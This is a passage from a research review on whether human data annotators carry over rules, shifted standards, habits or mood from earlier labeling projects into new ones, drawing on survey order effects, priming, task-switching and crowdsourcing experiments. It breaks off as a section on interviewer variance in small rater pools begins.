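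Carryover between projects depends on the kind of influence that had an effect in the last two rows. A rater knowingly applies a rule to medical answers for a month and then judges more medical answers, which requires no hidden cue. We therefore can't use the older priming studies as support for carryover, or the failures of priming as an argument against it.

One failed replication comes closer to a rater's situation. In 1979, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many of them about hostile acts, and then judge someone whose behavior was ambiguous. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, compared people who had unscrambled 80 percent hostile sentences with people who had unscrambled 20 percent. The two groups' ratings differed by about 0.08 points on scales from 0 to 10, in the expected direction on one measure and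 the opposite direction on the other. The researchers concluded that the method doesn't produce a routinely detectable effect.

Here the topic stayed the same, but people had only handled hostile sentences, not judged them by any rule. If this applies to labeling, a month of reading vile text wouldn't by itself make ambiguous text look vile. Carryover would have to come from the rules a rater practiced and the standards they formed while judging.

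### How far the comparison holds

The most reliable order effects may depend on an ongoing conversation with one interviewer, which raters lose when they change clients. In the reporters experiment, people have just told an interviewer that Russia should admit American reporters, and they would look unfair to that interviewer if they then said Russian reporters should be kept out. One explanation of the abortion result is similar. After answering a question about birth defects, people may assume that the next question is about other reasons, because an interviewer wouldn't ask the same thing twice. A new client hasn't asked the rater anything before and doesn't know how the rater answered on earlier projects, so the rater has no reason to try to look consistent or to assume that a question excludes something already covered. To the extent that these effects come from the conversation, they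 should vanish between projects.

People can judge an item against an earlier one even when the two come from different askers, just as a block feels lighter after a heavy one no matter who hands it over. But the Scandinavian results cast doubt on comparison as the explanation for the abortion effect, so it is unclear how much of the survey evidence would apply when annotators move from one client to another.

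Raters also differ from survey respondents in having written guidelines, which are supposed to settle how they should answer. According to Eckman and colleagues, opinion questions are especially open to influence from earlier questions because many people have no fixed opinion and make one up when asked. A rule against naming any dose, for instance, leaves a rater little room to apply an opinion about doses carried over from earlier work.

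That only helps if raters read the rule. Survey respondents tend to skip instructions and seldom click on definitions, particularly when they think they already know what the term means. An experienced rater is likely to think they already know what "harmful" or "helpful" means. Some raters are also under pressure to hurry. Order effects also occur on topics people care about. Many Americans have firm views on abortion, but in one of the 2014 samples the question order still moved the total by 10 points.

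Raters may also apply one client's rule thousands of times during a project, while a survey respondent may answer the earlier question only once. Bless and Schwarz note that information becomes easier to recall the more often people use it. They also allow that people can store a judgment they have made very often and retrieve it later. This repetition could make carryover between projects stronger than any order effect in a survey. It would also make carryover a different process, closer to habit, so its size can't be estimated from the survey percentages.

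Order effects also occur within a single labeling project, which suggests that the comparison with surveys is at least reasonable. Survey answers may also persist between interviews. When researchers re-interview people and remind them of their previous answer, people tend to say that it still applies, even when it may be out of date. A familiar painkiller question might remind a rater of an old answer in the same way, though researchers gave the survey respondents their old answers and a rater would have to rely on memory.

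### What weakens the effect

Other relevant information can dilute the influence of an earlier question. In the original marriage research, the correlation of 0.67 dropped to 0.43 when people had answered questions about their job and leisure time as well as their marriage. The failed replication makes this result hard to rely on, but Schwarz and Bless cite similar findings. Thinking about the disgraced politician reduced trust in politicians in general less when people also thought of trustworthy ones. In an election study by Simmons, Bickart and Lynch, earlier questions had less influence on political judgments as election day approached, presumably because voters had more other information in mind.

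Schwarz and Bless explain this by comparing a judgment to an average of everything a person has in mind. In its simplest form,

judgment = (sum of the values of all considerations) / (number of considerations)

Suppose each consideration in favor of the direct painkiller answer counts as +1 and each one in favor of caution as -1. If a rater remembers two points from the new, lenient guidelines and one warning from the old, strict project, the average is (2 - 1)/3, or 0.33. With eight points from the new guidelines, it rises to (8 - 1)/9, or 0.78, and the old warning hardly matters. A month of practice on the old project may instead have left the rater with five warnings. With only two new points, the average is then (2 - 5)/7, or -0.43, and the rater picks the cautious answer. These numbers are invented, and real considerations don't all have the same weight.

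If judgments work like this, what a rater does between projects should matter more than how long the gap is. During a week without labeling, the rater might forget some of the old warnings but would learn nothing new to compete with them. An afternoon of worked examples from the new guidelines could reduce carryover more.

These results don't show how fast the influence fades with time alone. Even a rater who changes projects as often as the screenwriter Fowler may go days between projects, and an effect that appears a minute after a question could easily be gone by then. Evidence on influences that last for days comes from experiments on learned rules rather than question order.

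## How learned rules and shifted standards persist

Carryover requires something from the old project to last until the new one begins, which may be anywhere from an hour to a couple of weeks later. Annotators could remember a rule, keep a shifted standard, keep a habit they learned from how their work was paid and reviewed, or remain in a mood caused by distressing work. Experiments have shown effects after as long as a week only for remembered rules, and they used quick sorting tasks rather than labeling.

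### Rules that stay in memory

Psychologists study leftover rules by having people switch between simple tasks. A participant might press a left or right key to sort objects, sometimes by size and sometimes by whether they have a mechanism. People do worse right after a switch than when the task stays the same. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* describes two explanations. One is that people have to set up the new rules. The other, called task-set inertia, is that the old rules are still active and interfere. Only inertia would be a kind of carryover, though both explanations could be partly right.

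Inertia seems to fade quickly. Evans, Herron and Wilding (2015), in *Direct Real-Time Neural Evidence for Task-Set Inertia*, recorded brain activity while people alternated between a memory task and a perceptual task, two trials of each at a time. A signal of remembering, which was useful only in the memory task, still appeared on the first trial of the perceptual task but was much weaker by the second. The leftover activity went along with a larger drop in performance after a switch, so it probably interfered.

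An influence that has mostly faded by the second item can't explain a wrong label the next day, but it could still affect a rater who alternates between two clients' tasks all afternoon. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reviews some models in which people also suppress one task's rules while they work on the other, and must overcome that suppression when they switch back.

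Old learning can interfere with new learning long afterward, as when someone types an old password after changing it. Psychologists call this proactive interference. Moutsopoulou, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2019), in *How long is long-term priming?*, studied what people remember after sorting an item. People store one link between the item and its category, and another between the item and the action they took. Both links still affected responses after 24 hours and after a week. Earlier research had found that such links survive hundreds of other trials and resist overwriting.

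One explanation is that each time people sort an item, they store another copy of its pairing with the answer they gave. When the item comes back, they give whichever answer comes to mind first, the stored one or the one they would work out from the current rules. More copies make the old answer more likely to come first. Pfeuffer, Moutsopoulou and colleagues (2018) found in *Multiple priming instances increase the impact of practice-based but not verbal code-based* that extra practice strengthens the link between an item and its answer, while extra repetitions of the pairing in words do not.

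In the painkiller example, a rater who has picked the direct answer to many versions of the question may pick it again before recalling the new guidelines. Rereading those guidelines might not help much, but practice applying them could. These errors would shift both preference and safety labels toward the old rule (assimilation). They should be most common among raters in a hurry and on prompts that appear in many projects, such as standard questions about drugs or weapons.

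However, these experiments tested links to particular items, and a general rule such as "prefer full answers about medicines" may not last in the same way. They also detected interference mostly through slower responses, and a rater with a minute to think can be slightly slower and still choose correctly.

### A standard that moves

People can also change what they count as "harmful" even when the definition stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The researchers had classed the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical based on other people's ratings. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching.

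The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students and fell from a third to about 4 percent for the rest. By the end, the second group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the first group hardly changed. The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. As the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent, students began to see more of the neutral faces as threats.

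In versions of the experiment with blue and purple dots, the shift still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. Compared with giving neither the instruction nor the bonus, the coefficient that tested for the shift was about 30 percent smaller with both and about 27 percent larger with the instruction alone, so telling raters to keep their standards constant may not work. An abrupt drop in the share of blue dots from 50 to 6 percent, which is more like a change of project, had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of them blue.

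Suppose a rater moves from a project where half the comments are abusive to one where 6 percent are. "Did you even read the article, genius?" would probably pass on the first project. On the second, it may be among the worst comments the rater sees that morning, and the rater marks it as abuse. Clear threats and polite thanks would keep their labels, so most errors would be on borderline comments. As with any shifted standard, preference labels should change less.

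The earlier project might not be the cause of this strictness. A colleague who had only worked on the mild project might object to the comment just as much. The seven experiments can't settle this, because none included a group that saw few blue dots, threats or unethical proposals throughout.

Two explanations of the shift make opposite predictions about carryover. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe range-frequency theory, on which people judge an item by its position between the mildest and the most extreme items and by its rank among all of them. If both count equally, then

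judgment = (position in the range + share of items that are milder) / 2

Suppose the "genius" comment has a severity of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so its position in the range is 0.4. If comments are spread evenly within each half of the scale, 40 percent of comments on the abusive project are milder than this one, compared with about 75 percent on the mild project. The judgment is 0.40 on the abusive project and about 0.58 on the mild one. A rater who marks anything above 0.5 as abuse would label the comment as abuse only on the mild project.

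Range-frequency theory predicts a temporary carryover toward leniency. On the first morning of the mild project, most of the comments in the rater's memory still come from the previous project, so the rater's judgment starts near 0.40 and is more lenient than the colleague's. As new comments replace the old ones in memory, the two raters come to agree.

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests instead that people may notice they are saying "yes" less often than before and lower their threshold to compensate. A rater used to marking half of all comments as abuse would then keep looking for more and be stricter than the colleague.

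Feedback can also reverse the shift. Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed 51 people. Each person did the task once with feedback and once without, and both times the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiment. When the computer told them after every dot whether they were right, they called fewer ambiguous dots blue, presumably because most of their mistakes were now false alarms. So if reviewers correct every label, raters may miss rare abuse instead of seeing too much of it.

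Other researchers have also found the shift, though not every time. Two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reproduced it with colors. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) had 138 students judge whether briefly described behaviors were signs of mental illness. As clear cases became rare, the students' concept of mental illness widened, but the effect was small and the study had only about a 65 percent chance of detecting it.

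The results for body size are less consistent. In earlier research that Albrecht and Spektor cite, the shift appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, repeated the experiment on women's bodies with 201 participants and found no significant shift. It attributes the result to the design, which showed too few images in the ambiguous range, and doesn't treat it as strong evidence against the effect.

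Nobody has shown that a shifted standard lasts until the next day. The experiments by Levari and Lyu each took place in a single session, and Albrecht and Spektor consider it unclear whether the change lasts or depends on the items people have just seen. Other researchers reanalyzed the original data and could explain the size of the shift by how preceding items and answers influence each new judgment. If that is the whole explanation, a shifted standard should wear off soon after the mix of items changes again.

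### Habits that pay and review teach

Suppose one client's reviewers reject a rater's work whenever the rater prefers a short answer. The rater learns to pick longer answers, and may keep doing so for another client who wants short ones. No experiment has tracked such a habit from one client to another, but several have shown parts of the process.

The closest evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who found that a standard learned under one set of conditions carried over into the next. About half of their participants first did the dot task with feedback. They became reluctant to call dots blue and remained so in the next part, where nobody corrected them and half the dots were blue again. In a second experiment, people judged how rounded or bumpy shapes were. Those who had started with feedback kept their stricter standard so firmly that the usual widening of the category didn't occur.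 In this study, though, one part directly followed the other.

People can also pick up habits from guidelines that the guideline writers never intended. *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) examined a dataset of conversations in which human assistants asked people about their taste in movies. More than half the sentences in the assistants' guidelines contained some form of the word "like". The assistants used it in their first turn in 72 percent of the conversations, and when they did, 58 percent of the users said it in their first reply.

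"Like" is a natural word to use about movies, so these figures alone are weak evidence. Hansen and Søgaard therefore ran a small experiment that asked online workers a question about movies, worded with "like", "love" or "prefer". Across 120 responses, the workers were much more likely to use the verb they had just read.

Such influence had limits in a second dataset, about booking movie tickets. It had two sets of guidelines that listed the details of a booking in opposite orders. Speakers mentioned the movie before the city in 75 percent of conversations when the guidelines listed the movie first, and in 57 percent when the guidelines listed the city first. But speakers mentioned the city before the theater about nine times in ten under both sets. The guidelines seem to have influenced speakers mainly where they had no strong habit already.

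The same could be true of a rater with a strong habit from an earlier project, so new guidelines might affect that rater less than their writers expect. This is only an inference, because Hansen and Søgaard didn't follow anyone to a second project.

Pay can have a delayed effect too. In *Task Sequence Design*, Yin, Chen and Sun had online workers do three short tasks, such as clicking a moving button as often as possible in three minutes. Each task offered a performance bonus of 4 or 32 cents. Workers who were offered 32 cents first and 4 cents for the later tasks did worse on the third task than workers who were offered 4 cents every time. The difficulty of an earlier task made no significant difference. A rater whose pay drops, as it did for people who moved from Musen to Nova, might likewise put in less effort. That would make the labels noisier, but it wouldn't push them toward the old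 guidelines.

Evidence over longer periods comes from people who take part in many psychology studies. Researchers pooled the records of 132 batches of academic studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The busiest tenth of the 7,498 workers had completed 41 percent of the work. The researchers later gave 100 workers a well-known set of trick questions. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5.)

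Workers who had completed more studies did better on these questions, with a correlation of 0.23, but the correlation was only 0.04 on new questions of the same type. Experienced workers had apparently learned the answers to familiar questions without getting better at spotting a trick. If labeling works like this, a rater would carry over verdicts on familiar prompts but not a general taste for directness or caution. That fits the week-long links to particular items, but it fits less well with Lyu's results, where people carried over a threshold and applied it to every dot. The records also don't show when each worker had last seen the trick questions, so we can't use them to estimate how long such learning lasts.

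A habit of choosing longer answers would mainly distort preference labels and could do so on any topic. A threshold learned from strict reviewers would mainly distort borderline safety labels. In both cases, the labels would shift toward what the earlier reviewers rewarded.

### Mood after distressing work

Some raters spend their days on violent or abusive material and then move to ordinary preference work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the strain could carry over into the new work, which they call a "workforce carryover pathway". They reason that people use their own feelings as information about whatever they are judging, and that distress makes people seek comfort.

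Suppose a user writes, "My dog died on Sunday and I can't face work tomorrow." One answer offers several paragraphs of sympathy, while another offers a sentence of sympathy and then suggests what to tell the boss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under sustained strain would favor the first answer, and that the preference would grow with the amount of distressing material they had seen. Strain should make little difference on a question about spreadsheets.

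The direction of the shift is uncertain. A moderator who has watched hundreds of violent videos might instead become numb and find the long answer overdone. In the failed replication of Srull and Wyer's experiment, reading many hostile sentences hardly changed how people judged someone's behavior, though a few minutes of reading unpleasant sentences is very different from months of moderation.

Public reports on moderators describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, little mental health support and pressure to keep working while distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider these reports good evidence of sustained psychological strain in content moderation and safety labeling. They have much less evidence about preference ranking, and they acknowledge that no public evidence shows strain from one kind of work affecting labels in the other. Their paper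 presents a hypothesis, formulas and a plan for testing them, but does not measure any effect on labels.

Even a clear change in a rater's labels might come from the current preference project rather than an earlier one. Preference work can also involve prompts about suicide or abuse, and the strain of reading them could affect the labels. An analyst would need each rater's work history to separate the two sources.

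Like fatigue, mood may not depend on what the earlier guidelines said, so comparing raters from strict and lenient projects could miss its effect. To detect it, a study would have to compare raters with others who had worked on harmless material.

The table compares the evidence for the four mechanisms. Each duration is the longest that researchers have shown, and the effects could last longer.

| What persists | Likely direction | Longest duration shown | Labels most at risk | Strength of evidence |
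|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in memory | Toward the old rule | About one item for active rules, a week for links to particular items | Familiar prompts on which the guidelines conflict | Good in quick sorting tasks, none from labeling projects |
| Shifted standard | Stricter when bad items become rare, but more lenient with feedback; effect of the earlier project itself unclear | One session | Borderline safety labels | Fairly good for the shift, weak for carryover |
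| Habits from pay and review | Toward what earlier reviewers rewarded | One session for a learned threshold, unknown for familiar questions | Preferences about length and style, borderline safety labels | Moderate within a session, indirect between projects |
| Mood | Possibly toward comforting answers | No effect on labels shown | Preferences in emotional conversations | Good for strain among moderators, none for its effect on labels |

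## What experiments on annotators have found

Experiments on labeling itself have also found that what people label first can change how they label what comes next, often by a few percentage points and sometimes by much more. But no published study appears to have trained raters under one set of guidelines, moved them to a conflicting set, and checked whether the old rules affected the new labels. The existing experiments change something smaller, such as the order of two questions or the images a worker sees first.

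### Two questions about the same tweet

In 2022, Beck and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, as two separate questions. Annotators labeled 46.6 percent of tweets as hateful when the hate speech question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second. The order mattered less for offensive language, which they found in 33.8 percent of tweets when that question came first and 35.4 percent when it came second. Perhaps someone who has just marked a sexist joke as offensive feels they have already registered the problem, and saves "hateful" for something worse.

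*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much the same team, found a far smaller order effect. The study randomly assigned 917 online workers to five layouts of the same task, and each worker judged up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. When the two questions alternated from tweet to tweet, workers marked 29.6 percent of tweets as hateful if the hate question came first and 28.2 percent if it came second. The layout mattered more than the order, since workers who saw both questions on one screen marked only 26.8 percent as hateful.

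In two of the layouts, which resemble a very quick switch between projects, workers answered one question for all their tweets and then went through the same tweets again with the other question. They labeled 59.0 percent of tweets as offensive when they looked for offensive language first, but only 54.4 percent when they looked for hate speech first. Hate speech labels fell less when that round came second, from 33.5 to 31.8 percent. Ordinary rudeness may have seemed mild after the search for hate speech, or the workers may have been tired by the second round. They had read both definitions before they started, so they didn't have to unlearn a rule between rounds.

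Kern and colleagues also trained BERT classifiers on the labels from each layout. These models are far smaller than the language models that developers now turn into reward models. Their accuracy on offensive language ranged from about 77 to 80 percent, depending on which layout produced the training labels. However, they did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they had probably learned few habits specific to one layout.

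### The effect of earlier items

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the same tweets to check whether labels drift during a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, they found that annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The researchers suspect fatigue or boredom. They could not rule out that later tweets happened to be less hateful or offensive, because everyone who labeled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. With 3,000 tweets in batches of 50, only 60 different tweets appeared in each position.

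Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked at the item immediately before. They reanalyzed existing datasets with a model that, in its simplest form, is

label = a + b × (previous label) + c × (expert label) + chance

The expert label serves as a proxy for the correct label. If workers judge each item independently of the previous one, b is zero. A positive b indicates assimilation to the previous label, and a negative b indicates contrast with it.

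Experiments have found both negative and positive values of b. When workers judged which of two events in a text happened first, b was -0.51 after the researchers excluded workers who always gave the same answer. On the scale used for yes-or-no labels, this means that the odds of an answer were about 40 percent lower if the worker had just given it. Workers may have compared each item with the last one, or they may have felt that a "no" was due after a "yes", as in the gambler's fallacy. In ratings of machine translations, b was positive. It was 0.03 among reliable workers and 0.19 among workers whose ratings failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers, it also shrank with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last third.

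Adding raters didn't remove the bias in the translation scores. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. With the average of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order so that the errors cancel. Carryover between projects would create the same shared bias if most raters came from the same previous client, but a project manager can't randomize their work histories.

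### Memories and beliefs that raters bring along

An earlier annotation project could also leave certain experiences fresh in a rater's mind. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had 104 people rate the harm in social media posts from 1 to 5. Sixty of them first read about a public dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority religious holiday, and discussed with an AI interviewer how it related to their own lives. The system then turned the conversation into a short first-person story. Their mean harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 among the 44 who had no such conversation. They called 17.3 percent of the posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5 percent in the other group.

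Annotators who had recalled their experiences also agreed with one another less, scoring 0.07 compared with 0.11 for the rest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier projects might likewise increase disagreement as well as shift the average if they reminded raters of different things. A client who checked only the average would then underestimate the projects' influence.

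People who had just discussed a painful topic with an interviewer may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues allow for this, but think it fits poorly with the lower agreement. They also wrote the 30 posts to be ambiguous and to divide readers with different backgrounds, and they regard the effects as an upper bound for ordinary posts. Participants could reopen their story at any time while they rated, so the experiment doesn't show that the influence would have carried over without that access.

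A rater might also carry over a belief about what AI systems can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a self-driving car in a simulator. In each of 15 pairs, the car drove legally in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, some participants watched the car overtake a slower vehicle safely, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash.

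The people who had seen the crashes preferred more cautious driving than those who had watched the other video (p = 0.015). The difference was modest, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video, so it is unclear which video had the effect. The researchers analyzed just 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and only the answers given with extreme confidence.

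Participants had good reason to use what they had seen, since the video showed the car they were about to judge. A rater who changes clients may have no such reason. Someone who has spent a month correcting a weak model's painkiller doses could come to distrust any specific dose from an AI, and pick the cautious answer even when the new client's model gets doses right. Comparing the two clients' guidelines wouldn't reveal this carryover, because the rater learned the distrust from the old model's mistakes and not from a rule.

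### Five images earlier

In a 2016 study, *How One Microtask Affects Another*, Newell and Ruths paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write five descriptive labels for each of ten images. The first five images varied by randomly assigned group, and the last five were the same for everyone. In one experiment, 119 workers started with pictures of food and another 119 with pictures of dance, sport, music and other cultural activities. Both groups then labeled the same five pictures of meals from around the world. Workers could not tell where the first set ended and the shared set began.

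To measure how far apart the two groups' labels were, Newell and Ruths used the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the differences between the groups' probabilities for every possible response x:

θ = ½ Σ |p(x) - q(x)|

Suppose raters from a strict project mark an answer safe 30 percent of the time, borderline 30 percent and unsafe 40 percent, while raters from a lenient project mark it safe 50 percent, borderline 30 percent and unsafe 20 percent. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, and half their sum gives a distance of 20 percent. This means 20 of every 100 labels in one group would have to change for the two groups' percentages to match. The distance ranges from 0, when the percentages are identical, to 100 percent, when the groups never use the same label.

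The formula is easy to apply to three possible labels but misleading for free text. Most words are rare, so two samples of 1,000 words will differ a great deal by chance. Newell and Ruths calculated that two such samples from the same typical vocabulary would appear about 65 percent apart.

They therefore had a computer program guess from each worker's labels which images the worker had seen first. If the earlier images made no difference, the program could only guess at random and would be right half the time. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + θ)/2. In the example above, it would assign every "unsafe" to the strict group and every "safe" to the lenient group, flip a coin for "borderline", and be right 60 percent of the time. No actual program can beat the best possible one, so a program with accuracy η shows that

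θ ≥ 2η - 1

An accuracy of 60 percent gives a distance of at least 20 percent, as it should.

In the experiment with meals, the distance was at least 51.3 percent, which means the program was right about 76 percent of the time. In another experiment, workers started with pictures of either food or kitchen objects and then labeled pictures that contained both. The distance there was at least 30.6 percent.

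The program used up to 25 labels from each worker, and small differences add up, so these figures don't mean that half or a third of the labels changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group picks a specific word over a general one 55 percent of the time and the other group 45 percent. The distance between the groups is 10 percent for a single label but about 38 percent for 25 independent labels together. A preference label is a single choice between two answers, so the comparable shift would probably be much smaller than 51.3 percent.

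The kitchen experiment also shows how quickly the influence faded. Newell and Ruths rotated the order of the test images across workers so that every image appeared in every position. The distance dropped abruptly after the first test image, from 28.1 percent, and was 12.4 percent by the fifth. If it had kept shrinking at the average rate for those five images, it would have been under 1 percent before the twentieth. This is only an extrapolation from five images, which is far less practice than a rater gets on a project.

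In the experiment with meals, workers who had started with pictures of food used significantly fewer food words than the other group. They used "food" less often and "spicy" and "sauce" more often. In the kitchen experiment, the food group also used "food" less often, and used words such as "coffee" and "cheese" more often. In both experiments, the food group used a wider variety of food words. After five pictures of food, workers apparently no longer thought it worth saying that a picture contained food, and paid attention to what kind it was.

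Something similar could happen to a rater who comes from a project full of dangerous medical answers. They might stop remarking that an answer discusses drugs, and check more carefully whether it gives the right dose for a child. If so, they would be more lenient than a newcomer on some items and stricter on others, and an average over all items might show no change.

Newell and Ruths also compared the effect of earlier images with the effect of telling workers what the study was for. Naming a funder with an interest in food or in other topics had no measurable effect on the program's accuracy. Workers' labels shifted about as much as with different first images, by at least 36.1 percent, only when they read an explicit statement of purpose and had to pick it out from a list. New guidelines might therefore counteract old habits if raters have to engage with them. However, no worker saw earlier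 images that conflicted with the stated purpose, so the experiment doesn't show which would have the stronger effect.

### Standards set by the first documents

Unlike labeling images, which has no right answer, grading search results requires judges to apply a standard. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, tested whether that standard depends on what judges see first. They varied whether the first 20 documents were of high, medium or low quality, then compared the grades judges gave the next 28. Judges who started with good documents gave lower grades than those who started with poor ones, by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, or a tenth of the scale's range.

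The search judges who had started with poor documents were more generous afterward, which is a contrast effect. This suggests that a rater who moves from an abusive project to a mild one would at first be too lenient, as range-frequency theory predicts, rather than too strict. The effect also showed up across 28 documents, so it was more than a reaction to the previous item.

Other studies of search judges found the opposite. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, describe an experiment in which judges who had just seen a perfect document were much more likely to call the next one perfect too. They also found assimilation in their own data, over 300,000 labels from almost 600 people who grade Bing search results. When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels in the session were 47 percent more likely to be "perfect". When it was "bad", later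 labels were 9 percent more likely to be "bad". The first label's influence was strongest at the start of the session and disappeared some time after the tenth label.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people start from their earlier judgment and adjust for the differences they notice. On this account, people adjust too little when the differences are hard to see, but when the differences are obvious, the new document looks better or worse by comparison. The amount of earlier material also differed, as Scholer and colleagues gave people 20 documents of similar quality, while the Bing analysis followed the influence of a single label. A month on one project is more like the 20 documents, which is a reason to expect contrast from a shifted standard, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

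The Bing judges' first label influenced their next few, even though they were better prepared than most people in these experiments. They had read tens of pages of guidelines and examples, passed a test, and faced regular audits. They were also paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

### Several tasks in one day

Thomas and colleagues examined more than 300 million small tasks done by over 100,000 workers on Microsoft's internal labeling platform. The tasks belonged to almost 3,000 "applications", each with its own kind of label, interface, language or region. Workers used an average of 2.14 applications a day, and only 28 percent kept to one. More than half worked on at least two within any 12 minutes.

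Workers' accuracy on items with known answers was 0.3 percent lower for each additional application they worked on in a day. Someone who worked on five applications would be about 1.2 percent less accurate than someone who worked on one. That difference is small, and switching may not cause it. Thomas and colleagues make no causal claim. Careless people might switch more, or people might switch because a task is going badly. Microsoft's platform also blocks workers whose accuracy is too low, which forces them to find other work.

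Even if switching did cause the errors, they might not come from carryover. The applications ranged from transcription to relevance grading, and many had no rules that could conflict with each other. Detecting carryover would require checking whether the errors matched the other application's rules. If carryover were the cause, a worker who grades health pages strictly for one application and leniently for another would make errors on the second that are mostly too strict. The published error counts are not broken down this way.

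Experiments on task switching have had mixed results. Newell and Ruths describe one in which crowdworkers were slower and made more mistakes right after a switch, but improved when they could earn a bonus for quick and correct answers. In Cai, Iqbal and Teevan's *Chain Reactions*, people made edits ranging from fixing punctuation to rewriting a sentence for a five-year-old. They started a difficult edit faster after an easier one, but didn't finish it faster or do it better. So an earlier task can change how people approach the next one without visibly changing the result.

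The Bing data contain one possible sign of carryover between sessions. Judges scored a web page about half a point higher, out of 100, for each time they had already seen a page from the same site, and those encounters were spread over many sessions. If familiarity is the cause, a rater who has read thousands of answers by one company's model might favor that model's style on later projects. But sites that come up often may also be better or more popular than the rest, which could explain part of the pattern.

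Working hours can produce differences that look like carryover. The Bing judges' average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it depending on the hour, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for who was working. A rater who works for one client by day and another late at night could therefore be stricter on the second project, regardless of the first project's rules.

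### No direct test

A direct test would randomly assign raters to different guidelines, then give everyone the same new guidelines and compare their labels. No such study appears to have been published for either preference or safety labels. In 2024, Beck and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether guidelines or tutorials anchor annotators' behavior. Vendors may have run such tests privately, since the results would help them decide how soon annotators can safely move to a new client.

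The existing experiments are a poor substitute for studies of carryover between projects, partly because they cover so little time. In the randomized studies of tweets, images and driving clips, people gave the earlier and later labels in the same sitting, whereas days can pass between projects.

Labels collected months apart are rare and hard to interpret. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Their new scores had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old scores, but the two sets of new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. The researchers had chosen most of these texts because the original scores conflicted, so the figures exaggerate how unstable ordinary labels are. Still,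 if a rater's labels change after a few months on other projects, a client can't conclude without a comparison group that the other work caused the change.

Both annotators recognized some of the texts but said they didn't remember the scores they had given. This is mild evidence against very long-lasting memories of particular verdicts, although a number on a 100-point scale is harder to remember than a choice between two answers. A learned link between an item and a response could still have affected the annotators without their recalling it. One annotator thought that several subjective texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next, the same kind of contrast that Scholer and colleagues measured.

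The experiments also never required people to switch from one rule to a conflicting one. The image workers had the same instructions throughout, and the tweet annotators knew both definitions from the beginning. At most, this evidence shows that earlier material changes judgments where the instructions leave room for it. A clear new rule might remove that influence, or raters might keep following the old rule out of habit, causing errors that no experiment with a single set of instructions could reveal.

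Finally, many of the participants were crowdworkers with little or no training. The sequence effect in translation ratings was about six times as large among workers who failed the quality checks as among reliable ones, so experiments with lightly screened workers may overstate the effect in well-run projects. But training could also increase carryover between projects. A rater who has studied tens of pages of one client's guidelines, passed a test on them and worked under regular audits has practiced the old rules far more than anyone in these experiments, and so may have more to unlearn.

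## What interviewer variance implies for small pools of raters

A small team of raters can produce a large number of labels. About 40 contractors labeled the data for InstructGPT, for example. If each rater has habits of judgment, whether from earlier projects or elsewhere, the labels contain much less information than the same number of independent labels would. Survey researchers have the same problem with interviewers, and they have a formula for how much information is lost.

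### Who asks the question

In 1929, the sociologist Stuart Rice described a survey of destitute men in New York. One interviewer, who wanted to ban alcohol, tended to record drink as the cause of the men's poverty. Another, a socialist, tended to record conditions in industry.

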